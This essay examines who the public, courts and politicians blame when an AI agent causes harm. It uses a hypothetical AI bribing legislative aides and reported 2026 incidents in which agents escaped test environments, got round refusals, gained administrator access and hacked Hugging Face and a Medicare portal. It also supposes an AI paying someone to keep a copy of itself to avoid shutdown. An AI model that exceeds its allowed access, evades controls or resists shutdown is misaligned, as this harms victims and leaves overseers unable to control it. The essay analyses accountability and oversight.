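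In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government or regulators, 7% chose the company that suffered the breach, and 14% didn't know. These figures add up to 99%, which leaves no room for the AI itself except through rounding. The poll is good evidence that Britons hold the company more responsible than its staff or the government, but it doesn't show how many of them also blamed the AI.

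In the YouGov poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, and 42% wanted independent audits before release. These remedies all apply to companies, and YouGov's published summary also lacks a figure for how many people wanted the system involved switched off. A politician who read the summary could reasonably conclude that voters wanted to punish the lab, but would not know whether they also wanted the AI shut down.

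Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business files. After a short lesson on legal fault, the mock jurors divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the deployer and the AI. They assigned the AI some fault in only 97 of 389 answers, counting each juror's answer on each case separately. The rate varied from about 10% for the weight-loss plan to 40% for the manuscript.

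These results look very different from those of the bank stories, where the AI's average blame was between 68 and 78 out of 100 when it chose the crime. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Nguyen and colleagues wrote about accidents, while the bank AI committed a crime on purpose. Their jurors had also just learned a legal test of fault, and had to make the shares add up to 100%. Bribery is deliberate, so an AI that offered bribes might get more blame than these AIs did. But if the public argument were mainly about legal liability, many people might not think of the AI as something that can be at fault.

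Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. The juror instead cut the deployer to 30% and raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%. In 71 of the 97 records where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved at least part of its fault to the victim or the user. Some of this is arithmetic, because the remaining shares have to grow to total 100% once the AI's is removed. After allowing for that, jurors still shifted fault away from the deployer in 26 of 95 records.

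A lab therefore wouldn't necessarily take all the blame that people would otherwise give its AI. Other jurors did give the AI's whole share to the deployer, and one reasoned that when nobody can hold a machine accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". In a bribery case, some of the AI's share might go to the consultancy's director or a client.

McManus and colleagues found the same shift of blame towards manufacturers whether people rated each party separately or divided up a total. This offers some reassurance that asking for shares correctly shows where blame is moving, although it can't show whether people have become angrier with everyone.

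Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that actual courts ask which people made which decisions, and under what obligations, rather than whether an AI is responsible. In their example, a 2023 lawsuit, families of patients insured by UnitedHealth allege that an algorithm wrongly denied the patients care. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions. Whoever wins, the court won't rule on whether the algorithm was to blame.

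Killoran and Park support this arrangement because they think AI systems lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires, and because a company could otherwise avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But they also argue that institutions should take the public's blame of an AI seriously as a sign of where something failed. In the consultancy case, convicting the lab's managers might be entirely just and still leave open whether the AI would do the same again for someone else.

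### Blaming the AI and wanting it switched off

Someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame software can still want it switched off, just as people ground a faulty aircraft without being angry with it. People can therefore unite against an AI without blaming it, as long as they believe that it is dangerous and that stopping it would help.

Carro and Lagnado asked participants how likely the theft would have been without each party's contribution. In the story where the developer had not tested properly and the AI chose the crime, participants put this likelihood at 19 out of 100 without the AI, 28 without the developer and 57 without Henry. As a group, they blamed the developer most but saw the AI as at least as necessary to the crime. The ratings were similar when Henry had ordered the hack, at 24 without the AI, 29 without the developer and 59 without Henry.

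This is mildly encouraging for a coalition against the AI, because people who think managers or foreign spies ordered the bribes could still agree that removing the AI would stop the payments. But participants may only have been noticing that a theft by an AI requires an AI, and they were judging a single past crime. People who think the lab's managers are corrupt might expect them to find another way to pay the aides, and would then see little point in shutting down this system.

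### Whether distrust spreads from one AI to others

A scandal about one AI could also change what people think of other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software and uses the damage as an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and does its job.

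The participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to behave immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average for chatbot assistants in general was 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the sabotage. For human assistants in general, it was 2.67 after the harmless story and 3.49 after the sabotage. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the individual human saboteur as more likely to behave immorally than the individual chatbot, with averages of 5.30 and 4.53.

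The double standard appeared in the second experiment, with 684 participants. Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked participants about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. A bad AI still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while a bad human didn't significantly affect their opinion of humanity. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another, as they tend to see members of groups they don't belong to. They also describe earlier work by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants, in which an AI's mistake in running a welfare programme damaged people's view of similar AIs more than a human's mistake damaged their view of other humans.

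The term "double standard" may be a little unfair to the participants. They have met thousands of humans, so they can't learn much about humanity from one dishonest human assistant, but most know far less about AIs. Different AI systems can also share training methods or the same underlying model, so a serious fault in one is some evidence about the others.

This kind of spillover could help opponents of a misaligned AI work together. If a bribery scandal at one lab made people wary of all AI systems, competing labs would find it harder to present the affair as one company's problem. But in both experiments the participants knew the AI had done wrong on purpose. Someone who believes a foreign government used the AI as a tool has much less reason to suspect other AIs. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions about morality straight after a short story, which is not the same as trust in a product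 that people use every day. Their stories also didn't name a developer or a country, so it is unclear whether people would also suspect their own country's systems. A general dislike of AI might lead to many different demands, few of which would stop the AI that was paying the bribes.

### Judging before the facts are known

Carro and Lagnado's bank stories begin by stating that investigations have confirmed what happened. Participants then learn who chose the crime and whether the developer was careless. If a real case were exposed, people would assign blame while still arguing about who had acted, and those arguments might last months.

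*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people assign responsibility when the facts are unclear. In four studies with about 1,800 participants in total, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the story did not show which member had caused it. One member was always human. Participants gave that person between 7 and 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when the other member was also human. They did so even when they had to imagine being that person themselves. Participants saw the AI as less able to act independently, which helped explain the shift.

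People also tend to put more of the blame on the human when both parties have clearly made mistakes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* found this among almost 5,000 people who judged accidents in which a human and an intelligent car shared the driving.

The AI got most of the blame in the bank stories because participants knew that it had acted on its own initiative. In the consultancy case, people would disagree about whether it had. Until that was settled, they would probably blame humans more, and the AI less, than Carro and Lagnado's figures for an AI that chose the crime suggest. It's harder to say which humans they would blame, because Nyilasy and colleagues described coworkers in an office, and a lab or a foreign government is a much more distant suspect. Their participants also had no political reason to prefer one culprit, while many people following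 a bribery scandal would.

Participants also disagreed widely. In the story where the AI chose the crime and the developer had not tested properly, the AI's average blame was 68, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) of 30 points, so many participants must have given it far more or far less. An average of 68 could come from broad agreement that the AI was fairly blameworthy, or from a majority that gave it 90 and a minority that gave it almost nothing. Such a minority could be enough to block joint action if it included the competing labs or one of the main political parties. Carro and Lagnado had only about 80 people in each version of the story, too few to show which groups gave the low ratings.

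## When the anger turns on the developer

People who are angry about the bribes can sue the lab, fine it, subpoena its records or stop buying its products. They cannot do any of this to the AI, which legally owns nothing and cannot be a party to a case. Participants in the bank stories blamed the AI heavily when it had chosen the crime, but anyone who took that judgment to a court or an agency would still need a person or a company to act against.

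### Bribery law when nobody ordered the payments

A prosecutor in a bribery case has to prove what somebody intended. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA) makes it a crime to "corruptly" pay or offer anything of value to a foreign official to win or keep business. It applies to American companies and citizens, to foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, and to their employees and agents. Paying through an intermediary is also a crime if the payer knows an official will get the money. Congress defined "knowing" to include being aware that this is highly probable, so an executive can't escape liability just by choosing not to find out.

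If the aides in the consultancy case worked for an American legislature, ordinary US bribery laws would apply instead, and these generally require corrupt intent too. But if the lab is American and the aides work for a foreign parliament, prosecutors would have to connect a delayed oversight bill to the lab's business. One precedent is *United States v. Kay* (2004), where a federal appeals court held that bribes to lower a company's customs duties and taxes could fall under the FCPA if they were meant to help it win or keep business.

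Proving who did the bribing would be harder. American courts hold a company criminally liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user, not a legal agent. On this approach, a manager who ordered the bribes through the AI would be as guilty as one who handed over the cash in person. If nobody ordered them, prosecutors could not point to a user with a corrupt purpose.

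An ignored warning might be enough to convict someone. If an engineer reported that the agent was probably paying officials and a manager let it continue, prosecutors could argue that the manager knew bribery was highly probable and authorised the later payments. No court appears to have decided whether failing to stop a program counts as authorising its payments.

The FCPA also has accounting rules, which cover only companies with securities registered in the United States. They must keep accurate books and adequate internal controls, and regulators can bring a civil case without proving that anyone meant to bribe. A listed lab whose AI had recorded bribes as consulting fees could face such a case even if every manager was innocent. The rules would be much less useful if the AI had paid the bribes with money that never passed through the lab's accounts.

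British law comes closer to punishing a company for bribes that its managers knew nothing about. Under section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person "associated" with it bribes someone to gain business or a business advantage for the company. Its only defence is to prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery. Section 7 covers any company that does part of its business in the UK. The Act also covers bribes to people outside government whose role requires good faith, impartiality or trust, so the payments to the journalist and the union official might count as well as those to the aides.

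An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company or on its behalf. The AI arguably does this, but the Act says "person", which in British statutes means a human being or an organisation. Prosecutors could point to the consultancy's director instead, since she did pay the aides, but she thought her client was an investors' group. A court would have to decide whether she had unknowingly worked for the lab, and whether she had meant to gain an advantage for a company she had never dealt with. If the AI acted alone, the answer to at least the second question is probably no, and the case against the lab would fail. This also appears to be untested.

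The director and the aides would therefore be the easiest people to convict, though the public would probably rather see others in court. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warns of "victims without perpetrators" in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* Prosecutors who want to convict someone more senior would have a reason to keep looking for an order from the lab's managers. Their search could keep the theory that the developer was behind the bribery in the news for months, whether or not such an order exists.

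### Regulators, plaintiffs and competitors

Civil law is less demanding about intent. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes an October panel at which Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, went through the options. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a recognised injury. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Both depend on the company's conduct. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Rieke said. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science that a company probably can't avoid responsibility just by saying that its AI acted on its own.

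Bribery would produce fewer plaintiffs than hacking. Hugging Face could point to its own damaged systems, but the harm from a delayed oversight bill is spread across the public, and few people could claim it as their own. A business that lost a contract because of a bribe might sue, as might the journalist's newspaper. Pursuing the developer would probably fall mostly to prosecutors and regulators.

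Companies also try to pass liability to one another. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites one large AI provider whose updated contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If another company had deployed the bribing agent, such a clause might decide whether that company or the developer eventually paid, but it would not stop a prosecutor from charging either.

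A competitor that stands to win the lab's customers has an interest in describing the bribes as the work of one dishonest company. OpenAI's competitors could not easily make this argument about the 2026 hacks, because some had similar incidents of their own. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. Meta attributed the hack to a mistake by Irregular, the firm running the test. A competitor with no bribery scandal of its own would be freer to blame the lab.

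### What American officials demanded in 2026

The US reaction to the hacks is the best available test of whom people blame when they have been told that an AI carried out the act. The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September that "it is humans who are responsible, not the AI," and that OpenAI's management was at fault. He had already urged a House committee to refuse the labs a liability exemption, arguing that making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. He may have exaggerated what the labs wanted. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, although OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

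The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar argument. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His argument works for an AI that follows orders, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions. His letter, quoted by CyberScoop, extended the inquiry to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". He later said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*,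 he objected to companies that warned of the end of the world and then disclaimed responsibility for their products.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. The bill had not passed by 9 November. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill builds on the federal anti-hacking statute, so it would not cover an AI that bribed people without hacking.

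Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

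State attorneys general sent at least two joint letters. In one, officials from 15 states wrote to OpenAI alone, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In another, 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress for rules covering the whole industry, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). Florida's attorney general also went to court.

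| Who | Main demand | Whose AI | Effect on a system already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | No liability exemption | Every lab's | None directly |
| Hawley and Murphy | Liability for hacking by agents | Every developer's and operator's | None, unless an attorney general sued to block it |
| 15 attorneys general | Preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers, stop the tests | OpenAI's | Tests stop until OpenAI shows they are safe |
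| Florida's attorney general | No new models without safety measures that an outside group approves | OpenAI's | None directly |
| 26 attorneys general | Federal safety standards, public findings after incidents | Every lab's | None directly |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced development | Every lab's | A new agency would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities |

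Liability attracted the widest support. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, all endorsed it. A company can be liable under existing law without Congress passing any new restriction on AI, so the idea suited both an administration that opposed regulation and critics who wanted far more of it.

Some conservatives rejected even developer liability. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared it to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal misuses an AI, but much less convincing when the AI itself commits the crime during the developer's own test.

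### From one company to the whole industry

The anger was first directed at OpenAI, but by September it had spread to demands about AI in general. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders' office cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 26 attorneys general argued that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning, a common training method that can encourage a model to take risky shortcuts by rewarding it for achieving a goal. If they are right, any lab that trains its models this way could have the same problem. The FTC's investigation also covers the industry, but it is weaker evidence of spreading anger because the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the hack.

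Formal proceedings more often stayed focused on OpenAI. A California nonprofit sued the company, and the state's attorney general subpoenaed it. OpenAI was the obvious defendant because it had admitted to the most serious incident. State officials also had leverage over OpenAI that they lacked over its competitors, because it had made commitments to attorneys general about safety decisions when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors those commitments, argues that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit must answer for the incident.

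Support for general rules was somewhat less bipartisan than it sounded. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) describes the 26 signatories as "including a Republican", while the 15 who wrote only to OpenAI appear all to have been Republicans. The Republican letter came closer to demanding a shutdown, because it called for an immediate halt to the tests.

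A bribery scandal might not spread to other labs in the same way. In 2026 hardly anyone claimed that Altman had ordered the attack on Hugging Face. Officials blamed OpenAI for failing to control its agents, so it was natural to ask whether other labs could control theirs. People would have much less reason to ask this if they believed that the lab's managers had ordered the bribes, since corrupt managers at one company are little evidence about the models at another. That belief would probably make people angrier than the hacks did, but they would direct more of their anger at a single firm.

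The 2026 reaction also can't show whether anger at a lab would make it harder to shut down its AI. OpenAI had already stopped the models involved by the time most of these officials spoke, so nobody had to build a coalition to force it to.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI's account of the hack, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes models that got round their controls and took actions "misaligned" with their assigned tasks. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that such language helps the company's defence. (Their article is unrelated to the mock-juror experiment.) In their view, a model's outputs result from human decisions, and the people at OpenAI set both the goals and the safeguards. They add that investigators who begin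 by asking why the model misbehaved have already accepted that the incident was new and mysterious.

This could matter a great deal in court. A plaintiff alleging negligence has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and Calo thinks this may be difficult when a model does something harmful for the first time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore concentrate on the warnings. A jury could find OpenAI's response to them careless without deciding what the agents intended. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not shut it down. On 5 July, an alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI applied partial fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

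Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, goes further, denying that the agents broke any rules. He is writing mainly about agents that hacked government websites while doing routine research, and argues that OpenAI could simply have forbidden hacking. That may be a fair criticism of how OpenAI set up the research tasks, but it doesn't describe the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents there escaped from an environment designed to keep them off the internet.

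Others think the incident's main lesson is that control over AI is weakening. Within a week of OpenAI's admission, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a growing gap between what AI can do and how reliably people can control it (CNAS, 2026). Fortune's headline, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), conveys the same alarm. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Hawley's subcommittee that agents now act so fast, and in such volume, that people often can't supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

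These views conflict less than the quarrel over vocabulary suggests. A company can be negligent in handling something that is hard to control, and the harder it is to control, the less excuse the company has for restarting a test after six weeks of warnings. The remaining dispute is whether competent management would have been enough to control the agents. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled, and the ignored alerts support that claim. But the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI's managers were only part of the problem.

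In the consultancy case, the approach Nguyen and colleagues recommend would let investigators ask who gave the agent access to money and who was supposed to check its payments, without having to settle whether it had aims of its own. People who disagreed about the AI's motives could still support that inquiry. But investigators should also examine those motives, because they would help predict what the AI did next. An agent that bribed aides because a badly written task rewarded it for delaying a bill might stop when someone changed the task, while one that wanted to avoid oversight might look for other people to pay.

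### Whether punishing the lab would stop the AI

The argument for blaming the developer is strong even if the AI acted alone. Fines can't deter a model, but a company that expects to pay for its AI's crimes has a reason to prevent them. Suppose that safeguards costing $40 million a year would cut the annual chance of a bribery scheme from 5% to 1%, and that the penalty for a scheme is $2 billion. If every scheme were discovered, the safeguards would save the company an average of $80 million a year in penalties (4% of $2 billion), which is more than they cost. If only one scheme in four were discovered, they would save $20 million, and the company would do better financially to take the risk. At that rate of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion before the safeguards were worth buying.

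These figures are invented, but the problem is real for bribery because both sides try to hide it. Liability can make the problem worse by giving a lab a reason not to look closely at what its agents do, or to keep quiet about what it finds. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a full list of such incidents, and cited an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related ones had "been happening for a while" internally. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wants mandatory independent audits, which would make incidents harder to hide. Painter's call for companies to disclose more about incidents has the same aim. Without measures like these, higher fines might lead labs to report fewer bribes without reducing the number that occur.

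The developer is also usually best placed to switch the AI off, because it runs the servers, holds the model's files and can cancel the agent's accounts. But OpenAI needed more than a few days to stop its models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it confirmed its models' role on 20 July, shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and inference (the running of trained models) on 25 July. On 29 July it found one last checkpoint, or saved version of a model, still active. OpenAI was trying to stop the models by then and had no obvious reason to delay. A lab whose managers were facing bribery charges might be slower, especially if its lawyers thought withdrawing the AI would look like an admission. If the AI had paid someone to keep a copy elsewhere, the lab might not be able to stop it at all.

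Blaming the developer becomes misleading when people assume that punishing it has solved the problem. A judge could fine the lab and its board could replace the chief executive while the same model went on working for thousands of customers. Most readers would reasonably assume the matter was closed. If the managers had ordered the bribes, removing them might well end the scheme. But if the AI had acted alone, it would have lost at most the consultancy, and its new managers would have less reason to suspect it once a court had found the old ones guilty.

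Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have proposed a scheme that separates who should pay from what to do with the AI. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, borrowing from medieval English law on animals. Under that law, the owner of a dangerous dog was responsible for it, but people killed wolves because nobody owned or could control them. An AI that bribes people for its own ends would fit neither category neatly, because its owner can pay damages but may not be able to control it. A court that treated the AI only as a dangerous dog would make the owner pay and might then return the AI to them.

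Prosecuting one lab would also leave other labs' systems untouched. A competitor might be training a model by much the same methods while trying to win over the disgraced lab's customers. Sanders and Casar's bill would apply to that competitor, as would federal testing standards of the kind the 26 attorneys general want, but neither depends on proving that anyone at the first lab was corrupt. A politician who had spent months blaming the bribes on a few crooked executives would find it awkward to argue for either.

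## When the scandal divides political parties

No politician had taken anything from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so Republicans and Democrats could both call for developers to be held liable without embarrassing a colleague. Bribery is more divisive because someone has to accept the bribe, and in the consultancy case several of the recipients work in politics. Once the newspaper names the aides, readers will ask which party they work for. That party's opponents gain if the public believes the worst about the payments, and its supporters have a reason to look for a less damaging explanation.

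### How people judge corruption in their own party

In *Turning a Blind Eye* (2013), Anduiza, Muñoz and Gallego Dobón asked people in Spain to judge a hypothetical corruption case. The offence was always the same, but the politician belonged to the participant's own party, a rival party or an unnamed party. Participants judged the offence less serious when the politician was from their own party. This gap was much larger among supporters of the conservative Popular Party than among Socialists, and it disappeared among people with medium to high political knowledge, according to Anduiza's summary for UABDivulga, *Double Standards in Tolerance towards Corruption* (2014).

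That last result is encouraging, but it might not apply to bribery by an AI. Someone who follows politics closely may still not know how to read an agent's logs or whether an AI could have arranged the payments on its own.

*Why do voters forgive corrupt mayors?* (Muñoz, Anduiza and Gallego, 2016), a later study by the same three researchers, examined why people stay loyal to a politician accused of taking bribes. In 2012, 1,500 people in Catalonia took an online survey. They read that a judge had accused a mayor from their own party of corruption over a park contract. The town had awarded the contract without a public tender to a company that allegedly paid bribes, and the cost had risen from 4.5 million to 9.5 million. Participants then rated how likely they were to vote for the mayor, from 0 to 10. Three separate experiments each varied one detail.

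| Detail in the story | Average likelihood of voting for the mayor |
|---|---|
| The party regrets the mayor's behaviour | 1.08 |
| The party accuses the opposition of lying | 2.11 |
| The mayor has governed badly | 0.86 |
| The mayor has governed well | 2.32 |
| Earlier mayors from other parties were honest | 1.01 |
| Earlier mayors from other parties were corrupt | 1.06 |

Support nearly doubled when the party called the accusation a political attack, although the judge and the contract were the same in both versions. Party leaders whose aides had taken money from the consultancy would therefore have an electoral reason to deny everything, at least until a court convicted someone.

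All of these averages are low, and people are probably harsher in surveys than when they vote. In the earlier research that Muñoz and colleagues review, candidates for the US House of Representatives who faced corruption charges lost 6% to 11% of their expected vote, and most still won. In Spanish towns, the governing party lost about three percentage points on average after an accusation, or 9 to 12 points if newspapers covered it extensively or the courts intervened.

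A more recent survey of 13,000 people in ten EU countries had similar results, according to *Europeans React Harshly to Corruption but Forgive Politicians from Their Own Party*, an article on the minor news site RUSSPAIN.COM. Most respondents condemned bribery but were more lenient towards politicians who shared their views. The article gives few details and doesn't say how much more lenient they were. However, Konstantinidis and Xezonakis did not find the same bias in Greece that Anduiza and colleagues had found in Spain.

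The bias might be weaker in the consultancy case, because few voters feel any loyalty to a legislative aide and a party loses little by dismissing one. On the other hand, nobody in the Catalan story disputed who had paid the bribes. When the payer is unknown, partisans can disagree about who paid as well as how serious the offence was.

### Whether party labels decide who gets the blame

People rely less on party when they know what each official was supposed to do. In May 2006, nine months after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo surveyed a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults, according to a dataset listing by START (2006), a terrorism research consortium. Participants ranked seven public officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and damage. Some saw the officials' parties, some their job titles,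 and some both.

In experiments, party labels sometimes led participants to blame officials from the opposite party. *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011), which reviews such experiments, reports that the labels affected blame in only 5 of 14 cases, and had even weaker effects when participants also saw job titles. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) found that Republicans and Democrats changed their minds in the same direction after learning the officials' job titles.

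Investigators in the consultancy case could use this by publishing what each aide had the power to do, such as keeping the oversight bill off a committee's agenda. People from both parties might then agree on which aides mattered most. However, the officials in the Katrina study were accused of doing their jobs badly. A job title is good evidence about that, but much weaker evidence about whether an aide knew who was paying. Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) also caution in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* that party labels are likely to be less informative, and more distorting, when people judge a government's performance in a crisis than when they judge a policy.

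### Legal political spending by the AI industry

If the scandal happened in the United States, many people would believe that the lab had bribed the aides, because AI companies and their backers already spend heavily on elections. This spending is legal and mostly public, and much of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals as long as they don't coordinate their spending with a candidate.

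Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes separate AI rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has affiliates that support Democrats and Republicans, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who sponsored his state's AI safety law. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Meta has set up its own super PACs, mainly for state elections.

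Brockman gave his own money, whereas Anthropic's donation came from the company, though a headline about "AI money" would probably obscure the difference. Neither donation is a bribe. A bribe buys a particular favour from someone who has a duty not to sell it, and the people involved hide it. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofit groups such as Public First Action can keep many of theirs private, which makes the contrast with covert payments less clear.

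Legal political spending is ambiguous evidence about who paid the aides. It shows that a lab or its executives care about a bill and will pay to influence politics, but also that they have a lawful way to do it. A company that can openly spend $20 million on elections has less reason to risk prosecution by bribing a few aides.

Accidental connections would be easy to find. Suppose the aides worked for four different legislators, and a lab's super PAC had supported 30% of all legislators. Even if the bribes had nothing to do with that support, the chance that the super PAC had backed at least one of the four would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The chance could be higher, because the super PAC and the briber would both be interested in legislators who work on AI. A reporter could then truthfully write that a legislator whose aide took bribes had also benefited from the lab's money. Most readers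 would see a pattern without asking how often it would arise by chance.

Leading the Future and Public First Action each support candidates in both parties, so either party could use the same records against the other. A party would only have to mention its opponent's donors and leave out its own.

### Australia's Medicare portal incident

In September 2026, Australian politicians had to explain what an AI agent had done to a government website. The incident is a useful comparison because it involved no bribery.

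While researching medical spending, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for vulnerability reports from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

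Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who leads the centre-left Labor Party, announced the breach on 24 September. He said the agent had found a way around repeated refusals and that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Information Age reported that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese ordered an urgent review, which would consider new laws, and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, according to Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

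A day later, researchers questioned whether there had been a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website. Its code sent anyone using the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no password, and it may also have published the internal file names that Albanese had mentioned. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (not the article's author), said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

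OpenAI's email to Services Australia suggests that the agent did more than read a badly configured page. In the passages Information Age quotes, OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created a small test file and read it back. The archived code could explain how the agent got in without a password. It fits less well with the test file, although Martin suggests that the files written to the server may have been charts the portal generated automatically. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that there was a vulnerability. The agent may therefore have got in without needing a password and then misused what it found.

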